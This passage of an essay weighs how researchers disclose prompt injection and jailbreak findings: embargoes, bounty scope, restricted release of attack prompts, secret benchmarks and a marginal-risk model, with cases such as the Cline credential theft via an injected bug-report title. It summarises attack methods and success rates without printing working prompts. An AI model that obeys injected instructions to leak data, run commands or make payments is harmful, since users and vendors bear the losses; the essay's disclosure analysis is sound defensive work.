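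Bargury regards the danger as the result of a design choice. Giving an agent more power lets it do more for its user, but also for an attacker who takes it over. Vendors decide how much of this risk to accept, and their customers bear the consequences. Public demonstrations help customers choose sensibly and put pressure on vendors to hold back features that are too dangerous.

Despite the post's title, Bargury accepts that vendors sometimes take risks without realising it, and that researchers should tell them about weaknesses in an agent's architecture, meaning the way its parts and permissions fit together. But Bargury rejects treating each successful prompt as a separate vulnerability. On this view, Radware was right to report ZombieAgent privately, because OpenAI could change how ChatGPT handled links. A new wording that makes ChatGPT name a fruit would not need an embargo.

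This is a useful distinction, but the comparison Bargury draws with malware is weaker. When security companies find a new virus, they publish its hash as soon as possible rather than reporting the virus privately to Microsoft or Apple. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it lets defenders recognise an exact copy without giving anyone the virus. Injections have no equally useful counterpart, since changing one word would change the hash, and publishing the text would give attackers the method. Criminals are also usually already using a virus when defenders share its hash, whereas they may not know about a researcher's new injection.

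Some models have become much harder to attack since Bargury wrote in April 2025. That weakens the claim that another working prompt will turn up the same day, at least for the best models in limited settings. Public scrutiny is still needed, because customers choosing an assistant need to know that one vendor repaired a leak in 81 days while another's was still open after 78.

A practical rule would be to report privately when the vendor can block a specific attack path, or when a new method makes attacks much more effective. A long embargo protects very little if a researcher has only found another wording for a method the vendor already knows works. The ACL's rule avoids some borderline cases by requiring notice of any new and specific technique.

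### Which reports bounty programmes accept

Many vendors run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. All four product cases involved private data, so they are close to what such programmes traditionally cover. Such programmes often exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from any disclosure programmes they have. Those programmes focus on problems such as stolen data and access to other people's accounts.

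Adversa used the same basic technique to steal data through Grok and to make Gemini produce forbidden content. It reported the data theft to xAI but did not tell Google about the jailbreak, because Google's programme excluded jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, though Adversa could not say what had changed at Google. Grok still leaked data, which shows that reporting a flaw that is in scope does not guarantee a fix.

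Because of the focus on stolen data, researchers who study injection may have to show private data leaving an account to get a vendor's attention. A harmless payload, such as one that makes an assistant name a fruit, is safer in an experiment, but the vendor may see only an odd answer. Researchers could use a test account filled with invented information to avoid exposing anyone, but they would still be building something closer to a working exploit.

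OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing even resolved flaws without permission, and OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. An academic who signed either agreement might be unable to publish the work or warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

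Private reporting does not require such secrecy. Anthropic also has a programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other vendors and publish once they have agreed on the timing, though it does not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly prompted Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities.

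Google has argued that bounties suit jailbreaks badly because solving them takes long work across several disciplines, and it directs people to feedback tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe a method or to learn whether anyone had read the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to xAI's email address for safety problems and got only an automated reply. These accounts come from two people who want better programmes, but anyone can check whether a vendor offers a proper form.

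Researchers may not be paid even when a report is in scope. Paul got no bounty for the Claude leak because Anthropic said it already knew about the flaw. Vendors have a fair reason not to pay twice for one flaw, but an outside researcher cannot check what the vendor knew.

### Legal protection

Researchers who test a commercial model may break its terms of use, and the vendor could close their accounts or sue them. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take such action against people who act in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. A safe harbour also helps researchers meet the ACM Code, which asks them to have a reasonable belief that they are authorised. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not clearly cover jailbreaks if the vendor's programme excludes them. The same doubt applies to an injection that the vendor regards as a content problem.

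The law gives researchers only limited help. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* describes a French law of 2016 that protects people who report a vulnerability in good faith, if they report it only to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. That protection would be of little use to an academic who intends to publish. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027. This should make it easier for researchers to find someone to tell, but such a policy doesn't necessarily include a promise not to sue them.

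Legal risk can also discourage vendors from answering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's records of a danger could help people sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this risk may explain some vendors' silence, though they have no direct evidence that it does in any particular case. Ignoring reports could also be a legal risk, since a researcher can publish the date the company first heard about the flaw.

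### Longpre's proposal for a shared system

Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI companies' own staff and chosen contractors miss too many problems, and that outsiders need a better way to report them. Their proposal covers flaws of all kinds, including bias, false answers and security vulnerabilities.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a three-part proposal by researchers. They drew up a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, such as protecting privacy and not harming users. They asked companies to protect testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. They also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to affected companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

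The third part addresses the problem of many vendors most directly, because one researcher would no longer have to find a dozen contacts and fill in a dozen forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that this can take a day or more. They released a working demonstration, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. Reporters must fill in six fields and can add up to 30, and the software suggests which organisations should receive the report. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to accept reports directly.

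Until more of them do, FLARE-AI mostly saves researchers from writing the same report repeatedly. A full coordination centre would also have to protect the reports it received, because a collection of attacks that still work on many companies' products would be worth stealing. Sending each report to more organisations would also make a leak more likely. The centre could reduce this risk by telling most recipients only what they need to fix their own products.

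A shared system still needs a rule for what happens when a vendor does nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, propose a limited embargo followed by publication with credit to the researcher. They take CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports since 1988, as their example. They also want the clearinghouse to publish how long repairs take for each model. Researchers could then base deadlines on how long vendors need, instead of choosing 30, 45 or 90 days by custom.

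## The view that findings should be published but attack material held back

A researcher who has warned the vendor and waited for the embargo to end still has to decide how much to publish. Supporters of restricted release would publish the finding, including how often the attack worked and what damage it could do. They would withhold the attack prompts, and sometimes the code, from the public, but might share them with vendors, reviewers or approved researchers.

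Supporters of this view mainly argue that most readers don't need the attack itself. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an article from the research group TAIRC, proposes splitting each evaluation into a public report and a restricted technical record. The public report covers the versions tested, the scoring rules, the failures, the repairs and the remaining risk. The restricted record holds the exact prompts, the full transcripts and any attack that still works, for the people who have to verify or fix it.

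A report of this kind can inform customers without helping anyone write an attack email. Suppose testers plant instructions in 200 emails, and an assistant tries to forward private messages in 30 cases. A confirmation step blocks 24 of these attempts, and the other 6 succeed. A customer learns that the assistant follows the planted instructions 15% of the time, that the confirmation step catches 80% of those failures, and that private data still leaks 3% of the time.

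Withholding the attack also delays criminals. In the earlier example where criminals were slow to find the flaw themselves, full publication allowed 20 break-ins a month for 6 months, or 120. If researchers publish only a description, criminals might need 3 months to rebuild the attack from it. Vendors have the complete material and still finish their fix in 6 months, so criminals can use the attack for only 3 months, which means 60 break-ins. But if criminals could rebuild the attack in a week, there would be about 115 break-ins, and withholding it would prevent very few.

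### What five teams held back

Four attack papers and a survey show how researchers have applied the idea. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents software that rewrites jailbreaks people have posted online and keeps the versions that work. For every test question, at least one of its five best jailbreak templates worked on ChatGPT. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on coding agents that plants instructions in the description of a tool. In tests on five real products, the agents ran the attacker's command about half the time, whatever the user had asked for.

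In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), one language model tried to talk three others into forbidden tasks over as many as ten turns and succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined parts of known jailbreaks into new templates, which succeeded 97% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveyed 50 papers on attacks and defences that use diffusion models, which generate images or text by refining noise.

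| Team | Held back | Who could still get it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Jailbreak templates | People with verified educational email addresses | To limit misuse |
| Xie and colleagues | Ready-to-use attack tools and the injections their system wrote | Nobody named | To avoid equipping attackers |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Successful prompts and two of the five test goals | Researchers who ask | Exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research |
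| Wang and colleagues | Harmful requests inside the templates, and the models' raw answers | Reviewers, for the answers | To balance openness against misuse |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Prompts, model outputs and attack code | Anyone, where the original papers released them | A map of the methods helps defenders more than attackers |

The teams also differed in how they notified vendors. Yu and colleagues told the makers of the large closed models before publishing. Wang and colleagues wrote to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, about five months before their paper came out. Xie and colleagues promised to tell vendors before publishing widely, but gave no dates.

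Owiredu-Ashley told nobody, on the grounds that the successful prompts used framings other researchers had already described. This fits the ACL's rule, which covers only new techniques. But if the exact wording was sensitive enough to keep from the public, it was probably also worth sending to the three companies whose models it had worked on.

### What remained available

In several cases, researchers released something more useful to an attacker than what they withheld. The clearest example is ADVERSA, for which Owiredu-Ashley withheld a few prompts but listed the attacking model among the released material. It is a large open model retrained so that it seldom refuses to write attacks, whereas GPT-4 had refused about 85% of such requests. Three of the retrained model's four successes came on the first turn, and the whole experiment took 65 minutes on four high-end processors. Anyone with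 similar hardware could presumably use the model to generate prompts much like the missing ones.

Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each template with a blank, but they say the same repository includes malicious requests from an older benchmark and a demonstration script that needs little more than an access key for the target model. As with harmless payloads, removing the content left the method intact. They protected the models' raw answers better, by putting them in an encrypted archive. This was sensible because those answers may contain usable harmful instructions, and reviewers need them to check the scores.

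Yu and colleagues restricted access to their templates but promised to release all their models and code, including the code that generates the templates. They also printed one template that had worked on four commercial models. They argued that the added harm was minimal because handwritten jailbreaks already worked well, but that argument supports publishing the templates as much as restricting them. The models they attacked are long out of date, so the templates now matter mainly as an early example of controlled access.

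*QueryIPI* has a similar inconsistency. Xie and colleagues wrote that they deliberately avoided releasing ready-to-use attack tools, yet their first page links to a source-code repository. The statement and the link are compatible if the repository leaves out the parts needed to run an attack. They also wrote that all their experiments took place in simulated environments, although they tested the five real products.

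Alotaibi and Ahmed described how attacks work without reproducing any. Their catalogue links to the original papers' code where it exists, so a determined reader can still get it. The survey also lists attack designs that nobody has published and defences that nobody has tested against an attacker who adapts. A skilled attacker might find that list more useful than a large set of old prompts. Defenders can use it too, and Alotaibi and Ahmed put the gaps in testing ahead of ideas for stronger attacks. They observed that disclosure practices vary widely across the papers they surveyed, and called for a more uniform norm.

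### Does collecting public material add risk?

Researchers disagree about whether a dataset can be unsafe when every item in it was already public. Richard Young and Gregory Moody seem to accept both views in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. They point out that other academics had already published all 1,554 prompts in the dataset, but they plan to give the text only to "bona fide researchers" who request it, as a precaution against dual use. They kept the dataset private during peer review and intended to start accepting applications with the final version of the paper.

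They began with 17,175 prompts from four benchmarks. After removing near-duplicates and unsuitable wording, they had five language models sort the remaining 3,133 into requests for working malicious software and requests for knowledge. For example, the bank would include a request for a program that records someone's keystrokes but not a question about how such programs work. Each prompt was given the majority label, and all five models agreed on 69% of the prompts.

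There is a good argument that this adds no risk. An attacker needs one request, not 1,554, and can write it without help. The labels record what each prompt asks for but not whether any model complied, so they don't show which requests work. The licences of two of the four sources also let anyone redistribute their prompts.

The opposing argument is that cleaning and sorting take work, and a finished collection saves everyone that work. ACM's advice to Quinn reflected a similar concern that linked records can reveal more than separate ones. Young and Moody mention a companion study that uses the bank to find "refusal directions", patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a refusal. Researchers study these patterns to understand safety training, but people also remove them from open models so that the models stop refusing. Separated examples help with both. The terms of use forbid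 training a model to write more malicious code, but a criminal would ignore them.

The answer therefore depends on what the attacker wants. The bank would be almost useless to someone who wants one piece of malware, but it would modestly help someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open model. That modest help is enough to justify restricting access, though the restriction can't achieve much. Young and Moody planned to publish the labels and the sorting code openly, and they note that other researchers could use the labels to rebuild a companion set of 388 knowledge prompts from its public source. The same approach would probably recover most of the bank.

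Collecting attack material can also keep it in circulation after its authors have withdrawn it. Young and Moody promise to remove any source author's prompts within 30 days of a request, keeping only the labels, but copies already downloaded will remain.

The ambiguity of "unsafe data" matters here too, because many of the bank's prompts would fail on a well-trained model, while those Owiredu-Ashley withheld had already worked on commercial models. Restricting the prompts that worked protects more people, because nobody else had published those exact texts.

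### Scoring models on secret attacks

Publishing a benchmark's attacks can also make its scores misleading, because a developer can train a model to resist those exact texts and get an excellent score without making the model much safer. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, cited both this problem and the risk of misuse when it decided on a private leaderboard.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the competition that supplied the attacks. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Gray Swan selected 4,700 successful attacks for its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. These attacks made most of the 19 models tested break nearly all the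 rules within 10 to 100 attempts per rule.

The published results are useful even though the attack texts are secret. Indirect injections succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 6% for direct attacks, so a company can see that documents from strangers deserve more attention than its own users' messages. The researchers also described the most common strategies and printed shortened examples, which gives designers some idea of what to defend against.

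A later competition, described in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, covered only indirect injection. To succeed, an attack generally had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks.

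Outsiders can get a score on the test without receiving the attacks, by asking Gray Swan to run it. Each scenario gives the model a half-finished task, such as checking a user's email, with a secret attack inside one of the messages or files. In most scenarios, software checks whether the model took the harmful action, and a language model rates how well the final answer hides that action. An attack succeeds only if it passes both checks, and the score is the share of attacks that succeed.

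People who would rather run their own tests can download the scenarios and the scoring software and supply their own attacks. They can also download 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model made by Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. Gray Swan's choice protects the closed models' customers but exposes Qwen's users to any risk the release creates.

Benchmark scores are not comparable with the 0.5% to 8.5% from the competition, because every attack in the benchmark had already succeeded against at least one model. Secret attacks also go out of date. The TAIRC article cites a US government test in which the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best newly adapted one 81%. Gray Swan therefore keeps running new competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

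### Checking results without the attacks

Critics of restricted release object that it makes results harder to verify, and JailbreakBench made the same complaint about withheld prompts. For example, Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each combination of goal and model in ADVERSA, and warned readers not to treat any of the figures as stable. The attacks succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52% for the success rate. Another team could narrow that range by repeating the attacks a few hundred times, but it would have to ask for the prompts first. Without the prompts, readers can still examine the released scores and the reasons the AI judges gave for them. The judges were the same three models that were attacked, so an outside check would be especially useful.

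*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* accepts that institutions can use a confidential record to bury embarrassing results. It would therefore require the public report to disclose any consequential failure, the version affected, whether anyone reproduced the failure and whether the vendor has fixed it. Independent reviewers should also be able to inspect the full record. Authors could strengthen these safeguards by publishing a hash of the withheld files, so that anyone who later received the files could confirm that they had not changed.

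Private benchmarks require more trust, because the same company chooses the attacks and runs the tests. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers evaluations to model builders and advertises a network of more than 15,000 testers. Some of the companies whose models Gray Swan ranks have sponsored its competitions, though there is no sign that it has favoured any of them. Gray Swan gives the full data from the indirect-injection competition to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, so they can check how it picked the 2,679 attacks, but ordinary readers cannot.

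### Who gets access

Access rules tend to favour people at established institutions. An educational email address, which undergraduates can easily get but many security engineers can't, is a poor test of whether someone will use a jailbreak responsibly. Young and Moody don't define a bona fide researcher, and Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of the two withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers" without explaining who verifies them.

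These rules could exclude people who do useful work. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, planned a study of 6,000 conversations but gave it up because of the cost. Published criteria and a deadline for replies would make access fairer. But somebody has to check the applications, and few academics will want to keep doing that for years after a paper comes out.

Gray Swan's arrangements favour large developers in a different way. Dziemian and colleagues share attacks with partner companies, giving each company those that target its own models and the open-weight ones. A developer outside the partnership can ask for a score, but the researchers do not promise it any attacks to train against. Newcomers can join, as Reflection did when it co-sponsored a Gray Swan bug bounty on indirect injection, but a university or small company may not be able to afford to sponsor one.

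Some inequality in access to attack material is reasonable, because a vendor can use an attack to protect millions of customers and a curious student can't. The case for favouring large vendors is weaker when a small developer's model has the same flaw and the developer's customers are just as exposed.

### Leaks and reconstruction

A leak can't be undone, and it becomes more likely as more people get access to the attacks, just as it does when researchers report to many vendors. The rules posted for Gray Swan's 2025 *agent red teaming* challenge required entrants to keep their submissions private only until 30 days after it ended. Entrants have therefore been free under that rule to post their own attacks since May 2025, though none of them has the whole collection.

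The permanence of leaks is also a reason to start with restricted release. Authors can publish a withheld prompt later, but they can't withdraw it once it is public. Even if the prompt leaks after a year, vendors may have had time to train newer models against the attack.

Reconstruction is a more serious problem because it requires no leak. Xie and colleagues designed their attack to exploit an agent's internal instructions, which vendors usually try to keep secret. In simulated tests with the same small amount of training data, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with the exact instructions, 20% without them, and 71% with related instructions that others had already posted online. A competent attacker could therefore find the most valuable input online and follow the paper's account of the search, without seeing the withheld injections.

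That would still take more skill than copying a finished attack. Restricted release works mainly against people who can't or won't do the extra work, and it is more effective when authors withhold whatever would take longest to rebuild. For ADVERSA, that was the attacking model rather than the few prompts it produced. Wang and colleagues would have gained more by restricting their templates than by blanking out harmful requests that anyone could type back in.

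## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Nobody has directly measured whether publishing prompt injection attacks helps attackers more than defenders. Studies of ordinary software flaws suggest that full disclosure brings attacks sooner. But most injections researchers have found on the web are crude, and few of the people who planted them seem to have used methods from papers.

### A model of marginal risk

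Because the question is about marginal risk, attacks that would have happened without the release don't count against it. Suppose a release gives attackers a method *m* months sooner, which leads to *a* extra attacks a month during that time. It also brings an effective defence *n* months sooner, which prevents *b* attacks a month. Then

net harm = *a* × *m* − *b* × *n*.

The earlier break-in calculation used the same monthly rate for both terms. The rates can differ, because more criminals may be using a method by the time a defence arrives.

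Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication leads to 10 extra attacks a month for 4 months, or 40 in total. It also lets vendors finish a defence 3 months sooner, and the defence prevents 30 attacks a month, or 90 over those 3 months. Publication then prevents 50 more attacks than it causes.

If no defence works, however early vendors start on one, *n* is zero and publication causes 40 extra attacks. The result is worse if attackers would never have found the method themselves, because *m* then lasts as long as the method works.

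Prompt injection is closer to this second case than most software flaws are. Gavish (2026) warned in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve it once and move on. But setting *n* to zero is too pessimistic, since vendors can close particular paths and train models to resist. Publication still helps defenders more than attackers if an early defence stops more than 40 of the 90 attacks, or about 44%.

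Users can also protect themselves before a flaw is fixed. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two rules of thumb. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A single injection can make any agent with all three leak data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent no more than two of the three unless a person approves its actions. A company could let an agent read customer records and strangers' emails but require an employee to approve every message it sends.

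If publication persuades enough users to make such changes, it can reduce harm even when *n* is zero. Preventing 5 attacks a month for a year would more than offset the 40 extra attacks in the example, since it would stop 60. But a general warning is enough to persuade users, so this argument supports publishing the finding more than the artefacts. The argument also gets weaker as warnings are repeated, because most people willing to act on one will have done so after the first few.

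### How AI differs from ordinary software

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked the same question about AI research in general. OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about misuse, and researchers on both sides of the resulting debate borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI research.

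In their account, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and expertise. How much a publication helps defenders depends on the same two things, and also on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how much it costs to deploy everywhere.

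By these criteria, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice, which no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

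Prompt injection partly resembles both examples. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with people who use AI to attack others, whereas prompt injection is an attack on the AI system itself. The vendor of a hosted assistant can distribute a defence at least as easily as a software patch. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and the defence will probably be incomplete because this weakness largely is.

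Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover a method themselves, but they think researchers should not justify publishing it on the grounds that another research group might. If every group relied on that excuse, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. In the model, *m* should therefore run until attackers would have found the method without any researcher's help.

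They also argue that publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. An original idea is most useful to experts who came close to finding it themselves. Experts could rebuild the code from the paper, so releasing code is most useful to less skilled people, and withholding it mainly holds them back.

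### Evidence from software flaws

Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared attacks on software flaws that had been fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. The journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also found that attacks reached more of the potential targets after full disclosure.

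This is good evidence that attackers act on disclosures, and they probably do so with injection too. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. People choose how to disclose a flaw, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy the flaws were to exploit. Attackers of ordinary software also have long experience of making money from published flaws, which few criminals yet have with AI agents.

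The comparison also leaves out part of the benefit, because it covers only disclosed flaws. In a course summary of the study, Bhattacharya gives the usual argument that full disclosure makes vendors produce better software in the first place. Better software would prevent attacks through flaws that nobody ever discloses.

Attackers can also act quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 that says attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Lent and colleagues take this as a reason to share findings publicly, because busy defenders need the help more than attackers do. But it is at least as good a reason to withhold a working exploit until a patch is ready. The figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it doesn't show how likely attackers are to exploit a typical disclosed flaw. They could probably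 act as quickly with prompt injection, since they can paste a published prompt into a web page in minutes.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory to show that people who only want to minimise their own losses may rationally choose full disclosure, and that such disclosure benefits society under some conditions. But they analysed software flaws, where a complete patch eventually ends the attacks, even if disclosure made them start sooner. Software is therefore a better guide to the harm from publishing a prompt injection than to the benefit.

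### What attackers have used so far

If attackers relied heavily on published research, its methods should turn up in real attacks. In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched for prompt injections in a web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. Many of those it found were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. However, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

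*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task, an approach public since 2022. Thousands came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away or expose them. Only 13 tried to steal data. In tests on 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, among smaller models that read the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

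Job applicants have been similarly unsophisticated. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés and found hidden text meant to influence automated screening in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. More than 90% of these hid only extra material such as lists of skills, which isn't prompt injection as defined here because it contains no instruction. That leaves about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the total. None contained the strange-looking strings that optimisation programs in academic papers produce.

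In 2024, the share of manipulated résumés in one dataset rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% to about 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise. If they are right, public knowledge of an attack led more people to try it. But only about 4% of the manipulated résumés contained instructions, and applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019. Publicity about injection could therefore explain most of the rise only if it also encouraged people to hide keywords.

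These searches mostly find attacks that resemble the ones researchers already know. Google looked for popular phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 phrases based on research papers and public reports. An attack like *TopicAttack*, which leads up to its malicious instruction gradually, might contain none of them. The web searches also missed private emails and pages behind logins. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers may succeed without anyone disclosing it. The lack of evidence that criminals use published methods is therefore only weak evidence that they don't.

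*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much attackers could gain from better methods. The study collected injections from pages that a real browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026, and tried them on seven models in 1,024 tasks. When an injection failed, a program rewrote it using the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The results for five of the models were as follows.

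| Model | Success as found | Success after rewriting | After rewriting, where the attack required an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

The people who wrote the original injections evidently weren't using anything as good as this program. If they did, the number of extra attacks, *a* in the model, could become large. But the comparison probably overstates what they would gain from reading a paper, because the program could adjust its attacks based on how each agent responded. The collection also came from pages that the agent's filters had flagged, so it may have missed the best real attacks. Claude Opus 5, which resisted almost all attempts in the July benchmark, was not among the seven models.

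The same results suggest that releasing the collected injections adds little risk, because they already existed on the web and rarely work. The rewriting method is more dangerous, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues discuss the risk of misuse only for the collected injections in their ethics statement.

Criminals show some signs of becoming more organised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found one injection containing a complete PayPal transaction, and templates that several websites shared. Forcepoint took the shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, though neither it nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by another company, Zscaler. In one, a fake software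 manual contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. When Zscaler tested the site on 26 models, four made the payment. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Such tools could make published research matter more, because one skilled person could use the papers to supply many customers who haven't read them.

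Successful attacks on major products have not needed elaborate wording either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. None combined more than three known types of construction, and many depended mainly on how the attacker delivered the text or got the data out. An attacker may therefore gain less from a new wording than from knowing how to get text into a particular product or data out of it.

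Defenders may also gain less from published test sets than their creators hope. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine ways injections differ and finds that most of the nine benchmarks it examined cover only a small part of that range. A vendor that trained its model on one of these benchmarks could still be unprepared for the attacks its customers face.

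### The attack on Cline

In early 2026, an intruder seems to have copied a researcher's attack on Cline, a coding assistant with millions of users. In December 2025, Cline's developers had set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could submit. Adnan Khan found that an injection in a report's title could let an attacker steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software (*Clinejection*, 2026). Khan reported this privately on 1 January and followed up three times, but Cline did nothing until he published the flaw on 9 February.

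Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the intruder had planted the injection on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article appeared, although the attack had looked like a result of the disclosure. Khan had tested the attack in a public copy of Cline's code, where Bargury concluded the intruder had probably found it. Khan also suspected that the intruder had used Cacheract, a tool Khan had released earlier that automates a later stage of the attack.

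In the model, *m* was zero for Khan's article in this case, because the intruder already had the method. The public test copy probably made the attack happen sooner, so researchers who plan to wait for the vendor should keep both their paper and their test material private. If Khan's suspicion about Cacheract is right, published attack code also helped the intruder, though not with the injection itself. The intruder might have managed without either, since another security company had already publicly described the same kind of mistake.

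The article clearly helped defenders. Saoud Rizwan (2026), in Cline's *Post-mortem*, wrote that the company removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes of publication, after the private report had achieved nothing in 39 days. Cline also tried to cancel its credentials but deleted the wrong one, so the intruder could still publish the altered version on 17 February. That version was available for about eight hours and installed a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Bargury thought the intruder was probably another researcher looking for bug bounties.

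Rizwan promised that any future automation of this kind would only read files and would be unable to run commands. So *n* was greater than zero in this case, even though the underlying model can still follow injected instructions.

### Coding agents and withheld code

Coding agents, which write and test software from a description, reduce the value of withholding code. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could assume that rebuilding code from a paper took expertise. An agent now supplies much of that expertise, so less skilled attackers can rebuild the code too. Google expects automation to make attacks cheaper.

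Defenders benefit in the same way. Bargury investigated the Cline attack with a coding agent and published the timeline two days after the altered version appeared. A small company that once needed a researcher's code to test its product may now be able to build a similar test itself.

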